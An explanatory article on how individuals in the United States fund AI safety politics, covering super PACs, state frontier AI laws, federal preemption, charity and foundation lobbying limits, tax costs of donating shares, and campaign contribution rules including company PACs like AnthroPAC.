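# Individual political giving for AI safety: candidates, PACs and non-deductible advocacy in the United States

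## The dispute over AI rules and the kinds of political money in it

Individual political giving for AI safety is money that people in the United States give to candidates, political committees and advocacy groups in the hope of winning laws that make the most powerful AI systems less dangerous. Unlike gifts to charity, these donations are not tax-deductible. They became prominent in the 2026 elections, when two organisations with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily on congressional races.

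Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Public First Action is an advocacy non-profit with its own super PACs, and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, gave it $20 million. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) put the two groups' combined fundraising at more than $200 million, based on the groups' own figures. It also counted at least $44 million spent on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June.

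### What each side asks legislators for

Safety advocates mainly want any company that trains a frontier model (defined in the laws at issue as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations) to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. Stricter versions of this demand also require an independent auditor to check whether the company follows its plan.

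Supporters of AI rules argue that developers know far more than anyone else about what their models can do, and that officials learn what the companies choose to publish. A working group of academics that advised California's governor compared this to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) repeated the comparison in its analysis of a state bill. It also printed a letter from Anthropic, which argued that without a legal duty, companies with ever stronger models may cut back their voluntary safety work to keep pace with rivals. Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already do, so complying would require little change from it. Molly White, a researcher who criticises the technology industry, sees the political fight as a mirror of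 the commercial one between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*. That is a reason to examine Anthropic's motives closely, but it doesn't affect the argument about information.

The industry-backed side wants to replace the patchwork of state laws with a single national standard that is lighter than the strictest state proposals. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, calls for a "broad, national, consistent framework", and the group's stated mission is to oppose policies that hold back innovation or help China overtake the United States in AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for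 One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the whole figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. He gives the example of a company that must verify users' ages under one law but may not keep the personal data needed to do so under another (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This seems a fair complaint about state technology law in general, but it is weaker against the frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

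The two sides are closer than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some regulation and want protections for children online. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that if Congress passed a comprehensive law, overriding state laws would be a natural part of the constitutional order. The two sides disagree about how much a federal law must require before it overrides state laws.

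### Four state laws and bills

California's SB 1047 was the earliest attempt at a frontier safety law and the strictest. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, wrote the bill. The version passed in August 2024 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks. It also required a yearly outside audit and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. Penalties for a violation that caused death, injury or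 property damage could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For any model that qualified by its initial training, those maximums would have been at least $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), and so did business groups. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), called safety regulation "critical" but said this bill would have stifled innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict duties on large models even for basic uses.

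Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The developer sets its own standards but must comply with them or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Amendments removed outside audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. CalChamber, CCIA and the trade group TechNet still asked for more changes, including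 a 60-day period in which companies could correct mistakes. They also repeated Newsom's argument about size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller developer with a powerful model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was also narrowed after the legislature passed it. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman, co-sponsored the bill and entered a race for Congress in Manhattan in October 2025. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The original required annual independent audits, banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls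 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she faulted broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The version she signed on 27 March 2026 drops the audits and the ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It is still tougher than California's law in some ways, since it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new state office write further rules. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Leading the Future supports this final version but spent about $8 million against Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger one.

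Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care against discriminatory results. Users also had to assess the systems' effects and tell people when one had influenced a decision about them. Manny Rutinel, a state representative who later ran for Congress, was one of the bill's sponsors. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the law. Before any court ruled, Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President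 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported.

### Preemption

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws, in this case those on AI. A federal statute can set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. A ceiling could therefore wipe out the effect of a state law that donors gave money to help pass.

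By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied certain federal broadband funds to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". EPIC argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws, and the order relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions rather than cancelling any law itself. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The White House has also pressured individual legislators. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican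 lawmaker in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill.

The bill closest to a national law is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which safety advocates had been asking states for. An earlier draft limited preemption to three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticized the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia objects to the length of the preemption, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

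The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Trahan has since proposed changing the bill from a ceiling to a floor, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the change. A floor would address the advocates' main complaint, but much of the industry's complaint would remain because companies could still face different rules in different states. Most Senate bills need 60 votes in practice, so Democrats will need some Republican votes. They will then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

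State officials have also proposed dividing authority over AI in ways that don't follow party lines. In November the National Governors Association, whose members come from both parties, asked Congress to handle risks of national and international scope and to leave states their authority over how people use AI, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported. Fiefia favors a similar split, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks. Some defenders of state power would therefore leave frontier safety to the federal government if it acted on it.

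### Primaries, general elections and safe seats

In most states, voters fill a seat in Congress in two steps. They pick each party's nominee in a primary, held months before the November general election, and then choose among the nominees. In New York, only a party's registered members can vote in its primary.

Many districts are safe seats, where one party's nominee is almost certain to win in November, so the main contest is that party's primary. New York's 12th district in central Manhattan, where Bores ran, is a Democratic stronghold, so the Democratic primary was likely to decide who would succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. Primaries also draw fewer voters than general elections, and the candidates all share a party label, so advertising can matter more. Colorado's 8th district, which Rutinel sought, is competitive. A Republican won it in 2024 by less than one percentage point, so the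 winner of the Democratic primary still faces a close race.

In California's top-two primary, all the candidates for a seat appear on one ballot, and the two with the most votes advance to the November general election, whatever their party. In a safe Democratic seat like San Francisco's, where Wiener ran, those two can both be Democrats, in which case the deciding vote comes in November.

### Four kinds of recipient

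Under federal law, donors can give to four kinds of recipient in these contests. A candidate's campaign spends its gifts, known as hard money, as it chooses. An ordinary PAC (political action committee) pools gifts from many people and passes limited sums on to candidates. A super PAC pays for independent expenditures, which openly urge a candidate's election or defeat and are not coordinated with any campaign. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy non-profit that may lobby without limit and do some election work. The caps below apply to one person's gifts in federal races in 2025–26; states set their own rules for state offices.

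| Recipient | Cap on gifts | Donors named? | Deductible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate campaign | $3,500 per election; primary and general count separately | Yes, above $200 in total | No |
| Ordinary PAC | $5,000 per year | Yes, above $200 in total | No |
| Super PAC | None | Yes, above $200 in total | No |
| 501(c)(4) | None | Usually not | No |

When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing normally lists the non-profit but not its donors. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced its own gift to the group.

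### From the veto to the 2026 elections

- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- October 2025: Bores enters the race for New York's 12th district.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the original RAISE Act.
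- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- February 2026: Anthropic announces its $20 million gift to Public First Action.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act.
- 14 May 2026: Polis signs the replacement for Colorado's AI law.
- 23 June 2026: Bores loses the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another sponsor of the RAISE Act.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
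- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.

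## Why charities and foundations cannot pay for elections, and what they can pay for

Charities do much of the work on AI safety, and a few large funders supply most of their money. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about effective giving), reports that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, raised more than $30 million in 2025. MATS, a fellowship programme for researchers, received nearly $40 million that year from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Money given to a charity or foundation cannot then go to a candidate or a super PAC, but it can pay for a good deal of work on legislation, including some lobbying.

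### The ban on campaign activity

Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income. In exchange, section 501(c)(3) of the tax code bars the charity from taking part in any campaign for or against a candidate for federal, state or local public office. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) names two clear violations in its *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*: giving to a campaign fund and endorsing a candidate in the charity's name. Chung (2025), in a report for Congress titled *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, traces the ban to an amendment that Senator Lyndon Johnson offered in 1954, which received almost no recorded discussion.

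The IRS can revoke a charity's status for any amount of campaign activity. It can also tax the charity 10% of the money spent, plus another 100% if the charity fails to recover the money in time. Managers who knowingly agreed to the spending owe 2.5% of it, up to $5,000 each time. A charity that loses its status this way cannot become a 501(c)(4), unless it is a church.

Charities may hold candidate debates, register voters and publish voter guides as long as they favour no one. This is harder for a group that works on one issue. According to Chung, the IRS may treat a guide as biased if it rates the candidates, compares their answers with the charity's own position, or covers only the issues the charity cares about. A scorecard of candidates' views on AI could do all three.

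Issue advertisements carry a similar risk. If a charity had run an advertisement in Manhattan in June 2026 thanking Alex Bores for the RAISE Act, it would have named a candidate and praised his record shortly before a primary, on an issue that outside groups had already spent millions on. The IRS treats each of these facts as a warning sign, even if the advertisement never mentions voting.

### How much a charity may lobby

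In tax law, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. A charity does direct lobbying when it contacts legislators, and grassroots lobbying when it urges the public to contact them. Legislation includes ballot measures, and federal regulations (eCFR) treat asking voters to support one as direct lobbying, because the voters are acting as the legislature. A charity may therefore campaign for a ballot measure on AI, within its lobbying limit. Comments to an agency about the agency's own policy are not lobbying, so a charity could have answered the Federal Trade Commission's July 2026 request for comments on preemption without using any of that limit.

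The statute lets a charity lobby if this is "no substantial part" of its activities, but sets no figure. Courts have accepted lobbying that took between 5% and 20% of a charity's spending, but they also look at staff time and at how central lobbying is to its purpose. Public charities other than churches can avoid this uncertainty by filing a one-page form under section 501(h), which replaces the vague test with a formula based on the charity's annual spending on its mission. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the bands, which Political Law Briefing (2026) also listed in June. For a charity that spends $2 million, they work out as follows.

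| Part of the charity's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | 12.5% | $250,000 |

No more than a quarter of the $250,000 total, or $62,500, may go to grassroots lobbying. If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying in a year, it would owe $12,500, a 25% tax on the extra $50,000. It would lose its exemption only if it normally exceeded the limit by more than half, which here means averaging above $375,000 over four years. The total allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity that spends $40 million can use only 2.5% of its budget for lobbying.

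Few charities choose the formula. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of those eligible had done so.

These limits do not seem to be the main reason AI safety groups have lobbied so little. *Stop donating to AI safety research* reports that the field's biggest 501(c)(4) spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Under section 501(h), a charity with a budget of $3.2 million could spend that much on lobbying without paying tax on it. The comparison is approximate because lobbying disclosures and tax returns count lobbying somewhat differently.

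The Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by charities in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). It reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidise the lobbying of the group in the case and had not stopped it from speaking. The Court noted that the group could run a charity for its other work and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, uses this structure, with a separate Action Fund that lobbies.

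### The tax on private foundations

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. The campaign ban applies to it in full, and it cannot use the 501(h) formula. Section 4945 of the tax code (*Taxes on taxable expenditures*) also taxes a foundation on any money it spends to influence legislation or the outcome of a specific election, and on most voter registration drives. The tax applies from the first dollar because a foundation has no lobbying allowance like a public charity's.

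The foundation owes a tax of 20% of the amount it spent. A manager who approved the spending and knew that it was taxable owes 5%, up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the mistake in time, for example by getting the money back, it owes a further 100%, and a manager who refuses to correct it owes 50%, up to $20,000.

A foundation that gave $1 million to a super PAC would owe $200,000 at once and another $1 million if it failed to recover the gift, and it could lose its tax exemption. The IRS might instead apply the 10% tax that covers all charities, which would lower the first payment to $100,000. It does not charge both taxes on the same spending.

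### What foundations may still pay for

Foundations may pay for research that takes a side on a bill. The Treasury's rules in *Propaganda influencing legislation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012) exempt "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Such a study may argue for a position if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own view.

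One example in the rules is a study which concludes that a pending Senate bill to ban a pesticide is badly needed, and which names the undecided senators on the committee. The study is exempt, but if it ends by telling readers to write to those senators, the whole study becomes lobbying. A report also loses the exemption if its publisher prepares it mainly for a lobbying campaign and sends it out only with a request to contact legislators. By the same logic, a foundation could pay for a report which concludes that Congress should require outside audits of AI developers, provided the report treats the case against audits fairly, goes to people on both sides and does not ask readers to lobby.

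Foundations may also advise a legislative committee or other official body that asks for help in writing, as long as the answer is available to all its members. A request from a single senator does not qualify. The foundation may give opinions as well as facts if the committee asks for them.

A foundation can also give a charity that lobbies a general-support grant, which the charity may use for any of its work. If the foundation does not earmark the money for lobbying, it owes no tax on the grant, even if the charity later spends all of it on lobbying. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* confirms this with the example of a charity that lobbies a state legislature on mental health law.

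A foundation may fund a specific charity project that includes lobbying, as long as its grant doesn't exceed the part of the budget that isn't for lobbying. If a charity plans a $200,000 project and budgets $20,000 of it for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, $20,000 of the grant is a taxable expenditure. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations could each give $100,000 and together pay for the entire project, including the lobbying. Neither may earmark its money for lobbying or tell the charity to hire a lobbyist with it. Each may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. For example, a foundation that learns that the charity spent $90,000 of a $100,000 budget on lobbying cannot rely on the same budget the following year.

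Foundations may give to a 501(c)(4), but only for work that a charity could do, such as research or public education, and not for lobbying, elections or voter registration. Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024) explains the required steps, called "expenditure responsibility". The foundation must look into the group's managers and its record with earlier grants. Both sides must sign an agreement that rules out lobbying and election work and requires the group to repay any money it misuses. The group must report its spending each year, and the foundation must report the grant to the IRS. The IRS's *Grants to noncharitable organizations* adds that the group must keep the money in a separate fund.

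A restricted grant can still help with lobbying indirectly. If a foundation grant pays for a study that a 501(c)(4) would otherwise have paid for itself, the 501(c)(4) has more money left for lobbyists.

### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, often one set up by an investment company. Donors take the tax deduction when they contribute and later recommend which groups should receive the money. The charity, called the sponsor, legally owns the money, so the ban on campaign activity applies to all of it.

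The sponsor may freely make grants to most public charities, including those that lobby within their limits. For a grant to a 501(c)(4), it must make sure the money goes to charitable work and carry out the same checks as a private foundation. If it doesn't, section 4966 imposes a tax of 20% of the grant on the sponsor and 5%, up to $10,000, on a manager who knowingly agreed to it (U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable distributions*). The law firm Adler & Colvin's *Expenditure Responsibility* dates this duty to the Pension Protection Act of 2006. The Treasury proposed detailed rules for these accounts in November 2023, and the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* still listed them as a proposal in May 2026.

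Many sponsors avoid the trouble of giving to 501(c)(4)s. According to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, most donor-advised funds and company programmes that match employees' gifts don't allow significant giving to these groups.

### How a wealthy funder can still act

These rules apply to money already inside a foundation or a donor-advised fund. A billionaire who has put shares into a foundation cannot take them back for an election, but can spend what they still own. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna pledged $50 million to Leading the Future from their personal wealth. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that they had never given to politics on a similar scale.

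Companies can give too. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders pledged another $50 million to Leading the Future, and Anthropic gave to Public First Action. A spokesman told CNBC that Anthropic's money was only for educating the public about AI policy and not for political purposes, according to the copy of the article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted. Section 4945 did not require that restriction, because it applies to private foundations and not to companies. Companies can't deduct lobbying or campaign spending as business expenses either.

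A funder can also set up a 501(c)(4) alongside its foundation, using money that earned no tax deduction. The 501(c)(4) can give to super PACs and pay other groups to lobby, but it cannot give to federal candidates.

Election work must not become a 501(c)(4)'s main activity, but the IRS has never defined that limit as a percentage. It looks at staff time, volunteers and equipment as well as spending. In 2013 it proposed clearer rules, which drew a record number of comments, but it never finalized them, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied a stricter test, under which a 501(c)(4) may have no "substantial" purpose outside social welfare. Chung found little case law on how this test affects political activity.

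Coefficient Giving has a 501(c)(4) arm, so it can legally fund lobbying. *Stop donating to AI safety research* found one large grant of this kind, $3 million in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies members of both parties. The post attributes Coefficient's caution to concern about its reputation, especially where advocacy opposes particular companies. It also repeats a January 2025 observation by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Coefficient had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. These are outside accounts, and Coefficient may describe its motives differently.

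Coefficient's staff have acted as private citizens, which the law allows if they do not use the organisation's money or name. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that some of them gave directly to Bores or to Scott Wiener. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main donor.)

Other AI safety funders have been more willing to fund advocacy. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, another forum post, lists a fairly large grant to the advocacy group Encode from the Future of Life Institute, which has its own 501(c)(4), and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

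One commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* doubted that the law explains the shortage of money for advocacy. He pointed out that charities that campaign about the dangers of advanced AI, such as Palisade and PauseAI US, are also short of money, even though foundations may fund them freely. In his view, most big funders simply dislike this kind of advocacy. The post's author agreed that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than an organisation's tax status, but still thought the gap was widest for 501(c)(4)s. The commenter seems right about general advocacy, which foundations could fund if they wanted to. The law matters much more for election spending, which no foundation can fund.

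### When one rich donor is enough

People who ask individuals for political money often confuse the need for money from sources other than foundations with the need for many donors. A super PAC or a 501(c)(4) that lobbies needs non-foundation money, but one person can provide it. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the Public First network and was its largest disclosed individual donor, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. ControlAI, which campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more when *Stop donating to AI safety research* was published.

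A small gift to such a group adds little to what larger donors give. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, $20 million of it in ten days, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added nothing to its first gift. A $1,000 gift would have added about 0.001% to the $80 million. Small gifts may have some value as a sign of public support. According to the forum list, the Secure AI Project, a policy group, said it wanted individual donors at any amount for that reason.

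The number of donors matters to a candidate's campaign because the law caps each person's gift at $7,000 across the primary and the general election. Greg Brockman can pledge $50 million to a super PAC but can give a candidate no more than any other donor can. Transformer's analysis of FEC data found that Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 by the end of March 2026. Under the cap, that took at least 27 donors, and Anthropic could not have given the money itself.

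### What $100,000 of shares can do

Many potential donors at AI companies hold shares that have risen greatly in value, and the cost of giving those shares away depends heavily on how they do it. Suppose someone with an income of $1 million in 2026 owns $100,000 of listed shares, bought years ago for almost nothing. If they sell, they owe 20% federal capital gains tax plus a 3.8% tax on investment income, or $23,800, which leaves $76,200. The cost of each gift is how much less the donor ends up with than if they had sold the shares and kept the cash.

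If they give the shares to a 501(c)(3), no one pays the capital gains tax, and the charity receives the full $100,000. The donor can also deduct the gift, but from 2026 only the part of their giving above 0.5% of income, here $5,000, is deductible, and top earners save at most 35 cents per dollar deducted. The donor therefore saves 35% of $95,000, or $33,250, and the gift costs them $42,950.

If they give the shares to a 501(c)(4), they get no deduction but still avoid the capital gains tax, so the gift costs them $76,200 and the group receives $100,000. The group can sell the shares and spend all the proceeds on lobbying without paying tax. If it spends them on elections, it owes 21% under section 527(f) of the tax code on its election spending or its investment income, whichever is smaller, and investment income includes the gain on donated shares. If the group put the entire gift into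 elections, about $82,600 would be left after tax.

If they sell the shares and give the proceeds to campaigns or a super PAC, they have $76,200 to give. That is enough to give ten candidates the legal maximum for both elections, with $6,200 left over. Giving the shares directly to a campaign or super PAC does not avoid the tax, because section 84 of the tax code treats the gift as a sale by the donor. Transformer first suggested that gifts to campaigns could avoid tax, then corrected its article in May 2026.

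| Use of the shares | Recipient gets | Cost to the donor | Cost per dollar received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to a 501(c)(3) | $100,000 | $42,950 | $0.43 |
| Give to a 501(c)(4), for lobbying | $100,000 | $76,200 | $0.76 |
| Give to a 501(c)(4), for elections | $82,600 after tax | $76,200 | $0.92 |
| Sell, then give to campaigns or a super PAC | $76,200 | $76,200 | $1.00 |

Gift tax doesn't change these figures. Federal law exempts gifts of any size to political organisations and, since late 2015, to 501(c)(4)s, and donors can deduct gifts to charity when calculating gift tax. State income tax reduces what is left after a sale. A Californian at the state's top rate of 13.3% would have about $62,900.

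For the donor in the table, giving $1 to a campaign costs as much as giving $2.33 to a charity or $1.31 to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies. On cost alone, the campaign is the better choice only if $1 there does more good than those larger sums would. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, estimates that gifts to politicians and PACs are worth roughly five times as much as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, which would easily make up for the difference in cost between the two. *Stop donating to AI safety research* repeats his estimate but notes that its author had not checked it.

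The gap is smaller for cash, since there is no capital gains tax to avoid. In the post's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. The gap can disappear for smaller gifts. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 in cash to charity in a year gets no deduction, because only giving above 0.5% of income is deductible, so the same gift to a 501(c)(4) or a campaign would cost the same.

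## How a gift to a candidate works

In the 2025–26 cycle, a person could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general elections together. Each spouse had a separate limit, so a couple could give $14,000. A runoff or special election had its own $3,500 limit. A donor could give the maximum to any number of candidates, because the Supreme Court struck down the overall cap on one person's gifts in 2014.

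The FEC adjusts the caps for inflation in each odd-numbered year. The law firm Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) gives the previous cap as $3,300 and says the $3,500 cap applies from 6 November 2024 to 3 November 2026. The FEC announced the increase in the last week of January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2025), so the 2027–28 figures should come in early 2027. Gifts made to 2028 candidates before that announcement already fall under the new cap, but donors can treat $3,500 as safe until then because the cap has never gone down.

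### From the payment to the refund

Suppose a donor gave Alex Bores $7,000 by card on 1 November 2025, shortly after he entered the race in Manhattan. Most Democratic campaigns take online gifts through ActBlue, a payment platform that reportedly charges about 4%. ActBlue would have kept about $280 and passed on $6,720, but the full $7,000 would have counted against the donor's caps. Giving by cheque would have avoided the fee. Republicans mostly use a similar service called WinRed.

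The campaign would put $3,500 of a $7,000 gift towards the primary and $3,500 towards the general election. It must account for the two sums separately, and before the primary it may spend the general-election money only on preparing for the general election. In a safe seat, where the primary decides the winner, the gift therefore adds only $3,500 to what the campaign can spend on winning the primary, or $3,360 after the fee. In San Francisco, where two Democrats can face each other in November, the general-election money can matter just as much.

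The gift arrived in the last quarter of 2025, so the campaign had to report it to the FEC by 31 January 2026. Later quarterly reports are due in mid-April, mid-July and mid-October, and campaigns file extra reports just before an election. Campaigns' announced totals usually include money for the general election, so they can overstate what a candidate has to spend on the primary.

Bores lost on 23 June. His campaign then had 60 days, until 22 August, to refund the general-election half or get the donor's permission to move it to another election, such as a 2028 primary. It could not use the money for debts from the 2026 primary, because this donor had already given the maximum for that election. If the campaign refunded the $3,500, the donor could give it to someone else.

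Donors who wait until after the primary can normally give a candidate only $3,500, because the campaign can then accept primary contributions only to pay off primary debts.

### Who may give

American citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) may give to candidates, wherever in the country they live. Other foreign nationals may not give to candidates at any level of government, even if they live and pay taxes in the United States. Researchers at AI companies who are on work visas therefore may not give, or help decide how a company PAC spends its money, but they may volunteer for a campaign.

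Corporations and unions may not give to federal candidates, but they may give to super PACs. Companies with federal contracts may give to neither. This ban also covers a consultant who personally holds a federal contract, but not a contractor's employee who gives their own money. The ban on contractors' gifts to super PACs may not last. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that some FEC commissioners and a federal district court have doubted that it is constitutional.

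Giving in another person's name is also illegal. A donor who has reached the cap can't give ten friends $3,500 each to pass on to the candidate, and an employer can't reimburse its staff for their gifts. Anyone who knowingly lets their name be used for such a gift also breaks the law, and serious cases can lead to prison.

### Bundling

Bundlers collect gifts from many people for one candidate. Each donor stays under the cap, but the campaign credits the bundler with the whole sum. Someone who persuades 40 colleagues to give the $7,000 maximum has raised $280,000. Bundlers often share a donation link with a tracking code. Campaigns must report the registered lobbyists who bundle large sums, but they do not have to name other bundlers.

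Giving among AI researchers often spreads more informally. Transformer found several public threads on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, in which posters urged readers to support particular candidates. Nobody in these threads needs to handle any money, but the effect can be similar, with many people in one social circle giving the same candidate close to the maximum.

An AI company may not collect its staff's gifts and send them to candidates, except through a company PAC.

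### Company PACs and AnthroPAC

A company can set up a PAC and pay its running costs, but the money the PAC gives to candidates must come from voluntary gifts, mainly from staff. Anthropic registered AnthroPAC on 3 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that each employee may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* gave the cap as $5,000 per candidate, but that is the limit on what a PAC may give a candidate, not on what a person may give a PAC.

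A new PAC may give a candidate $3,500 per election, the same as a person. The cap rises to $5,000 once the PAC has been registered for six months, has more than 50 donors and has given to at least five federal candidates. AnthroPAC reached six months in early October, so the lower cap applied to it in every 2026 primary before then.

By mid-October AnthroPAC had taken in $360,074 from staff in 384 payments, according to Transformer, which runs an online tracker of political money from AI companies. About 50 people had given the $5,000 maximum. Many others had made payments averaging $416, apparently monthly, which would total just under the maximum over a year.

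Employees who give to AnthroPAC don't choose the candidates. A board with members from both parties oversees the PAC, which expects to back people who share Anthropic's aims on federal AI policy. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, an article from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, quotes a Politico reporter who put the PAC's gifts at 55% to Republicans and 45% to Democrats. By contrast, about 69% of the political money Anthropic's staff gave directly in the second quarter of 2026 went to Democrats and 13% to Republicans.

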